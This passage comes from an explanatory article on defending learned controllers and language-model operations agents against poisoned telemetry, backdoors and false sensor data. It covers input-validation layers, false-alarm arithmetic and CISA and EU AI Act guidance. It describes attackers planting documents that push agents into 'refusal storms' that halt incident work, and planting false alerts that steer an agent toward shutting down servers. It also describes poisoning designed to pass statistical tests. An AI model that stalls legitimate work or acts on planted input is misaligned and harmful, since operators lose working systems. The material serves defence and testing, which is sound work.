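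Honest heater records contradict a false one, but honest data rarely counteracts a backdoor in this way because it hardly ever contains the trigger. Adding clean text does not teach a language model how to respond to a phrase that the text does not contain. The same could be true of a learned controller whose trigger is, for example, a rare combination of readings, though nobody seems to have tested this on telemetry. Huang and colleagues varied the share of altered steps but not the amount of honest data, so their results do not show whether the number of altered steps or their share matters.

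For backdoors, then, an operator should not assume that a large archive is safe because outsiders contributed only a tiny part of it.

### Robust fitting and filtering

Robust fitting limits how far a few bad records can shift the result. In the heater example, the ratios of output to input after the attack are 2, 2 and 1. Their median is still 2, so the room warms by exactly 10 degrees. As with the car's speed readings, the median is reliable only if fewer than half of the records are false.

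It also does not protect against small changes to every record. Lowering all three outputs by 5% gives a gain of 1.9 with either method. The attacks on VRFT were of this kind, since the attacker could slightly alter the entire record.

Filtering removes suspicious records before the fit, but it has to judge them against a reference that the attacker has not already shifted. An obvious rule is to fit all the records, discard the one that fits worst and fit again. After the change to (3, 3), the least-squares line misses the three outputs by 0.64, 1.29 and 1.07, so this rule discards the honest record (2, 4). The gain then falls to 1.1, and the room warms by 18 degrees instead of 14.7. Measuring each record's distance from the median ratio, which the change did not shift, would have picked out the false record.

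Records of a physical process are harder to clean than unrelated examples. Each temperature is the result of one step and the starting point of the next, so one false reading spoils two records. Russo (2022) notes in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* that most robust methods therefore don't apply directly to control. He also cites earlier work suggesting that, even in ordinary regression, no estimator is likely to recover the truth against a fully adaptive attacker, however much data it has.

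Russo also examined whether statistical tests can detect poisoned records. In one example, the true system is

$$x_{t+1} = 0.7\,x_t + 0.5\,u_t + w_t$$

where the commands $u_t$ and the disturbances $w_t$ are random. The attacker replaces the recorded commands with new random numbers from the same distribution. Any test of the commands alone will pass them, but they have nothing to do with the recorded outputs, so the estimate of 0.5 shrinks towards zero as the record grows. A controller fitted to these records would conclude that its heater does almost nothing.

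Testing the relationship between commands and outputs exposes this attack. The F-statistic, which here measures how clearly the commands affect the output, was about 233 with 1,000 honest records and 0.15 with the poisoned commands. An operator who knows the heater works would reject the data immediately. Russo then designed a subtler attack that distorts the least-squares estimate and still passes the classical tests, including those of residuals and correlations.

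### Tracking where records came from

A record's provenance is which device produced it, when, and who has changed it since. Russo and Proutiere considered both an attacker who interferes during the experiment and one who alters the data later. Signed and chained records, like those He and Yu proposed for operations agents, protect only against the second.

Provenance is also useful after an attack. If an operator finds in March that someone tampered with a sensor in January, the source and date of each record show which ones to remove before refitting the controller. Without that information, the operator has to discard the whole archive or keep the false records. The operator also has to keep earlier versions of the controller, because a controller that learned from false records in January may have made bad decisions that affected the February records.

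### Trials on trusted data

An operator can test a controller before relying on it. With the poisoned gain of 1.36, a request to warm the room by 1 degree produces a rise of 1.47, so a small, harmless trial reveals the error. The trial has to use a thermometer and a log that the attacker could not access.

The KTH team measured the damage in much the same way, by running each poisoned controller for two weeks in an untampered simulation of the apartment. A building owner with such a simulation could run the same test and would probably notice the large oscillations. But engineers often choose data-driven control because they have no good model of the building. Without one, they must test on the building itself, slowly and with a simpler controller ready to take over.

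A trial also has to cover the conditions in which the controller will work. The controller that had learned half the true heat loss left its heated room 1.5 degrees too cold when it was −10 °C outside. At 15 °C outside, the room would be only 0.3 degrees too cold. An operator might blame that error on the thermometer, so the controller could pass a test in May and then fail in January.

Backdoors are harder to find this way. Without the patch, the backdoored robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for the clean policy. If those rates are exact, an operator would need several thousand trials of each policy to tell them apart reliably, and even then would learn only that one is slightly worse.

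## Assembling an input-validation layer

Every defence in the seven cases stops some attacks and misses others, so an engineer has to combine several. An input-validation layer is software that accepts or rejects each telemetry reading before it reaches the learned controller. It works best with a limit on what the controller can do.

The table lists the checks in a sensible order, with examples mostly from the earlier cases. None of the studies above tested all eight steps together, so the order is based on reasoning about what each check needs.

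| Step | An attack it stops | An attack it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the sender | An intruder rewrites readings on the link | Someone holds a warm lamp beside the sensor |
| Check format and units | Text arrives in a field meant for a number | A false number arrives in the right format |
| Check freshness | An intruder resends yesterday's messages | An intruder delays messages for a few minutes |
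| Limit range and rate | Reported glucose jumps from 120 to 400 | Reported glucose creeps up by 10 per reading |
| Compare independent signals | One of three speed sensors reads too high | One false satellite signal corrupts two of the three |
| Test against physics | One grid meter reads too high | Several meters change together by $Hc$ |
| Score for anomalies | One tank gauge contradicts the others | All the gauges show a combination common on normal days |
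| Bound the action | A malicious model orders ten times the right dose | A false reading leads to an overdose below the limit |

Authentication comes first because a time stamp cannot be trusted if an intruder can rewrite it. The software has to check a reading's units before applying a range limit, and check that two readings come from the same moment before comparing them. The learned detector comes late because it is the hardest check to interpret. If the water-balance check fails, an engineer knows which tank to inspect, but a high anomaly score may not show where the problem is.

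### Authentication and its limit

Message authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it on the way. In a common method, the sensor and the receiver share a secret key $K$. For each reading $y$, the sensor computes a short tag

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(\text{sensor name},\, n,\, y)$$

where $n$ is a message number that rises by one each time. The function $\mathrm{MAC}$ is easy to compute with the key and practically impossible to predict without it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An intruder on a Bluetooth link who changes a glucose reading from 120 to 200 therefore also needs a new tag, and cannot compute one.

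Because the receiver holds the same key as the sensor, anyone who breaks into the receiver can forge readings. Digital signatures avoid this because the sensor signs with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key that cannot create signatures. Signatures take more computation than a shared key, but they suit connected vehicles, whose messages many roadside computers need to check.

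Both methods protect a reading only after the sensor computes the tag or signature. Suppose an attacker alters the sensor's software to add 80 to every measurement. The sensor measures 120, changes it to 200 and then computes a valid tag for 200. The receiver can conclude only that this sensor sent 200. A warm lamp beside a thermostat has the same effect without any change to the software. In the attack on I-SIG, a genuine vehicle signed false reports of its own position.

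Authentication still forces the attacker to reach the device or its surroundings instead of working from anywhere on the network. It limits the damage best if every sensor has its own key. If 1,000 sensors share one key, an attacker who extracts it from a single stolen sensor can impersonate all of them. With separate keys, the attacker can impersonate only the stolen sensor, and the operator can revoke that sensor's key.

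### Format, units and freshness

A format check confirms that a message contains the expected fields and that each field holds the right kind of value. It can reject "not a number", the special value computers use for the result of an impossible calculation such as zero divided by zero, before it spreads through later calculations. A range check that rejects readings below 40 or above 400 would accept this value, because any test of whether it is larger or smaller than something else is false.

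A range check can miss errors in units. If someone changes a unit setting at the SWaT plant so that the controller reads 5 gallons a minute as 5 litres a minute, the flow appears slow but still possible. The receiver should therefore have a fixed unit for each sensor and reject any message that declares another. A message still passes this check if the attacker changes the number instead, because its format is correct.

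Fields that hold outsiders' text need sanitization as well, because a false explanation typed into a user-name field is valid text.

Freshness checks guard against the replay of old messages. Yesterday's readings carry valid tags, so authentication alone would accept them again. The receiver can reject any message whose sequence number is not higher than the last one it accepted. An intruder cannot renumber an old message without invalidating its tag, because the tag also covers the number.

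However, numbering does not reveal a delay, because an intruder can hold back every message for an hour and then pass them on in the right order. To guard against this, the sensor includes the time in the authenticated message, and the receiver rejects anything too old. The age limit has to allow for ordinary delays, and an attacker can use that allowance. If the receiver accepts glucose readings up to ten minutes old and the patient's glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute, a delayed reading can be 30 mg/dL too high. The sensor and the receiver also need accurate clocks. If they set their clocks by satellite navigation, false satellite signals can shift the time.

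An attacker who controls the sensor can simply put new numbers and times on old readings. Physical watermarking can expose this kind of replay.

Old information can mislead a language model too. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and servers, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose labelling every piece of evidence an agent uses with its source, a level of trust and a time stamp that shows how fresh it is. An agent could then tell that a log entry describes last week's failure rather than a current one.

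### Comparing independent signals

The same survey proposes a check for systems that produce metrics, traces and logs. The software extracts comparable features from each, written $\phi_m$, $\phi_t$ and $\phi_\ell$, and accepts the telemetry if

$$d(\phi_m, \phi_t, \phi_\ell) \le \delta$$

Here $d$ measures how much the three disagree. It can be the largest difference between them after rescaling, or a learned score. The engineer sets the threshold $\delta$ on clean data before testing any attacks. Otherwise the engineer could choose a threshold that happens to catch the attacks in the test, and the result would be weak evidence that it catches others.

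Suppose the feature is the share of web requests that failed in the last minute. On clean data, the three sources differ by less than one percentage point in 99% of minutes. An intruder then writes false errors into the logs. The metrics show 4% failures, the traces 4.2% and the logs 12%. The eight-point gap is far above the threshold, so the check raises an alarm.

The check misses a flood of real faulty requests, because all three sources record them correctly. It also misses a false explanation in a log entry, because the wording does not change the number of failures. Bilal and colleagues warn that correlated sensors can agree and still be wrong. They recommend treating a disagreement as a reason to seek confirmation or to give the agent less freedom. They propose the check but report no experiment testing it.

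The engineer also has to set the threshold using data that nobody has tampered with. If an intruder is already writing false errors at that point, large gaps will look normal and the check will accept them later.

Physical plants allow more varied comparisons. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Staff can, for example, listen to a pump to check its reported speed, because an attacker on the network can change the reading but not the sound.

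### Bounding the action

The last step assumes that false data have passed every earlier check. The cap on insulin doses in GlucOS is one example. For an agent that changes servers or networks, Bilal and colleagues describe a gate that allows an action only if it meets three conditions:

- the access and change rules permit it
- the state of the system after the action would satisfy every safety rule
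- the evidence behind it comes from known sources and is consistent

The model can propose actions, but a separate program approves or rejects them, and the model must not be able to bypass it. Suppose a website has three copies of its database, and a safety rule requires at least two to be running. An attacker plants false alerts that lead the model to propose shutting down two copies. The change rules may permit shutdowns and the evidence may look sound, but the program calculates that only one copy would remain and blocks the shutdown.

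The gate would let the agent install malicious software on one copy if no rule covered where software comes from. Operators can reduce the damage with a canary release, which means trying a change on a few servers first and undoing it if errors increase. This works well against a repair that breaks something immediately, but it would miss malicious software that behaves normally for its first week.

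### How many alarms are real

A check that almost never raises a false alarm can still produce mostly false ones. On the glucose monitor's 288 readings a day, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about three false alarms. Suppose one reading in 100,000 is false and the detector catches 95% of those. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}050}$$

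At three a day, 1,050 alarms take about a year to arrive. If each takes 15 minutes to investigate, an operator would need about 260 hours to find one false reading, and would probably stop investigating the alarms long before finding it.

Catching every false reading instead of 95% of them would hardly help, since only about one alarm in 1,000 would still be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, because about one alarm in 12 would be real, although a stricter threshold would usually also miss more attacks.

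Adding checks increases the number of false alarms if any one check can raise an alarm. Four checks with independent 1% false-alarm rates would together produce about 11 false alarms a day. Authentication and message numbers add few, because a legitimate message almost always passes them. Most false alarms come from the later checks, which rely on limits for how unusual a reading may be.

An engineer can also wait for several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in ten years, and the detector would still catch 86% of attacks at their third reading, ten minutes after they begin. But real errors are correlated. A patient who goes for a run may produce half an hour of unusual readings, each of which could set off the detector.

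CISA asks operators to know how many false alarms to expect and to compare that number with the number of true alarms. It warns that false alarms distract staff, cause unnecessary shutdowns and can lead to further human error. The comparison is possible for worn bearings, which fail at a fairly steady rate, but much harder for attacks. The figure of one in 100,000 above is invented, and no operator can measure the real one in advance, because an attacker may do nothing for years and then falsify every reading for an hour.

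### What to do after an alarm

When a check rejects a reading, the controller must still act. An attacker who knows how it will respond can trigger a rejection on purpose, often just by corrupting a few messages so that their authentication tags no longer match.

The simplest response is to keep using the last accepted value, which works for a single lost message. Suppose someone airs the heated room from the first section, it cools to 19 °C, and an attacker then blocks the sensor. Without feedback, the controller keeps using 19 °C and adds 3.4 degrees of heat every half hour instead of the usual 1.6. The room reaches 25.9 °C after two hours and would eventually reach 39 °C. A time limit on the held value would prevent most of the overheating.

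The controller can instead estimate the missing reading from a model. In the heated room, the estimate would follow the expected warming back to 21 °C and the heater would return to 1.6. But an attacker who blocks the sensor can also open a window. If this doubles the heat loss, the room falls to 13 °C while the estimate stays at 21 °C. The estimate is safe only as long as nothing happens that the model does not account for.

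A third possibility is to switch to a fallback controller. This removes the learned model's mistakes, but the attacker may be trying to trigger the switch. At the simulated junction in Cologne, the fixed timetable delayed drivers more than any of the attacks with fake vehicles on one approach. If the operator switched to it whenever a report looked suspicious, an attacker could cause longer delays by sending obviously fake reports than by sending convincing ones.

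Language-model agents have a similar weakness. Bilal and colleagues describe attacks that plant documents to make an agent refuse to continue, so that work on an incident stops. They call a run of such refusals a refusal storm, and suggest limiting how many refusals the system tolerates before it switches to other sources or a reduced but safe mode.

An engineer can make forced fallback less attractive to an attacker by rejecting only the suspect sensor and keeping the learned controller running on the rest. A fallback controller good enough to run for days also helps. The system should return to normal only after the readings have been sound for some time. If it returns as soon as the alarm ends, an attacker can make it switch back and forth. A fallback controller that reads the same false sensor offers little protection, as in the insulin pump example.

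Stopping is safe for some machines and dangerous for others. A small robot can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision. An insulin pump can suspend delivery for a short time but not for days, and a power grid cannot stop without cutting off its customers. If a system's standard response to an alarm is to stop, anyone who can trigger the alarm can shut the system down.

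Asking a person brings in knowledge that the software lacks, but an attacker can use false alarms to tire that person out. Bilal and colleagues list fatigue, time pressure, misplaced trust and unclear responsibility among the reasons human approval fails, and advise against repeated requests that contain little information. They found no study mainly about how people perform over long periods alongside a language-model agent in operations. CISA adds that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand, and that problems can escalate before an operator notices them. A plan to return to manual control therefore needs regular practice.

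In some situations it is right to stop and in others it is harmful, so a test has to include both. Bilal and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 100 replayed incidents, half of them with an essential source of evidence removed. If the agent stops or asks for help in 42 of the 50 incomplete cases and 6 of the 50 complete ones, it scores

$$\frac{42}{50} - \frac{6}{50} = 0.72$$

An agent that always stopped would score zero, and so would one that never did.

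### Testing with an adaptive attacker

Suppose each of four checks catches 90% of a set of recorded attacks. If their misses were independent, only one attack in 10,000 would get past all four. An attacker who knows the checks does not pick attacks at random, though. In the notation of the first section, with $s_i$ the score that check $i$ gives an input and $\tau_i$ its alarm threshold, the attacker looks for

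$$\max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \; H\big(f(x+d)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_i(x+d) \le \tau_i \ \text{ for every check } i$$

A slow drift in reported glucose can pass the range limit, the rate limit and the anomaly detector for the same reason: each step looks ordinary. If one such attack exists, the attacker can use it every time, so the figure of one in 10,000 is meaningless.

Recorded attacks cannot be used to test whether the layer withstands an attacker who knows the defence, because whoever made them did not know it. The tester has to know the checks and their thresholds, be able to retry after each failure, and attack the whole layer instead of one check at a time. Published defences of language models have often failed such tests, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

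The tester should also try to cause false alarms. A layer that blocks every harmful dose but lets an outsider force manual control three times a day has a serious flaw, and a test that counts only successful intrusions would miss it.

Bilal and colleagues set out a practical procedure for testing operations agents. The tester first lists the tools the agent may use and the places where an attacker can insert data, then runs the same tasks with clean and manipulated inputs. The tester should report the rate of successful attacks, unsafe uses of tools, blocked attempts to get around the gate, refusal storms, and any extra cost or delay. Testing the same agent without the defence shows how much the defence contributes. The survey found much better evidence for agents that read and diagnose than for agents that make changes.

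For physical plants, CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for that purpose, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in production. Engineers should run adaptive attacks in the first two stages, because a successful attack could damage a working plant. They should repeat the attacks after each model update, since an attack that failed against the old version may succeed against the new one.

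### What CISA and its partners recommend

CISA published its principles on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The voluntary guidance covers AI in infrastructure generally, and several of its recommendations apply directly to false telemetry.

CISA asks operators to ensure that any process using AI can return to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so. It advises them to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to log the system's inputs and outputs. Operators should also include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the plant's network. CISA also says that language models almost certainly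 should not make safety decisions in these settings.

The principles do not specify which thresholds to use, how many false alarms are acceptable or in what order to apply the checks. One example, a fictional system that predicts generator failures, requires erroneous alarms to be "rare" but gives no number. They also recommend regular attacks by friendly testers, but do not specify how much the testers should know about the defences.

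CISA advises operators to keep refining their models with new plant data, partly to reduce false alarms, but each update gives attackers another chance to poison the model. The guidance mentions poisoning and calls for a data-integrity programme, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether a gradual shift in the data comes from the plant or from an attack.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text. These systems must reach an "appropriate level" of all three throughout their lives. Manufacturers must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Robustness may come from redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

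The article requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to several of the attacks described above, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. Systems that keep learning in use must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence their future inputs.

Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and compare the legal terms with those of machine-learning research. It is also unclear whether Article 15 requires a defence against false telemetry from an authorised sender. The article covers attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and inputs that cause a model to make a mistake. A driver who reports four nonexistent cars through a properly registered radio is authorised to send messages, and a controller that gives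 the longer reported queue a green light has made no mistake given its data.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the earlier date covers critical infrastructure and the later one medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

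Some of the systems in the seven cases may fall outside Article 15. Under the European Union's amending law, AI that only optimises performance or improves efficiency does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A traffic controller that shortens queues might or might not count as one. Article 15 also does not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft and have their own safety laws. For certain other products, the Commission can limit the article's requirements where existing law gives at least equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to say which ones.

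Like CISA's principles, Article 15 sets no detection rate, false-alarm rate or type of attacker to test against. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Technical standards should supply more detail, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that regulators will presume that a manufacturer following the published standards meets the matching obligations. Until those standards appear, the maker of an insulin system must decide for itself whether three false alarms a day are appropriate.
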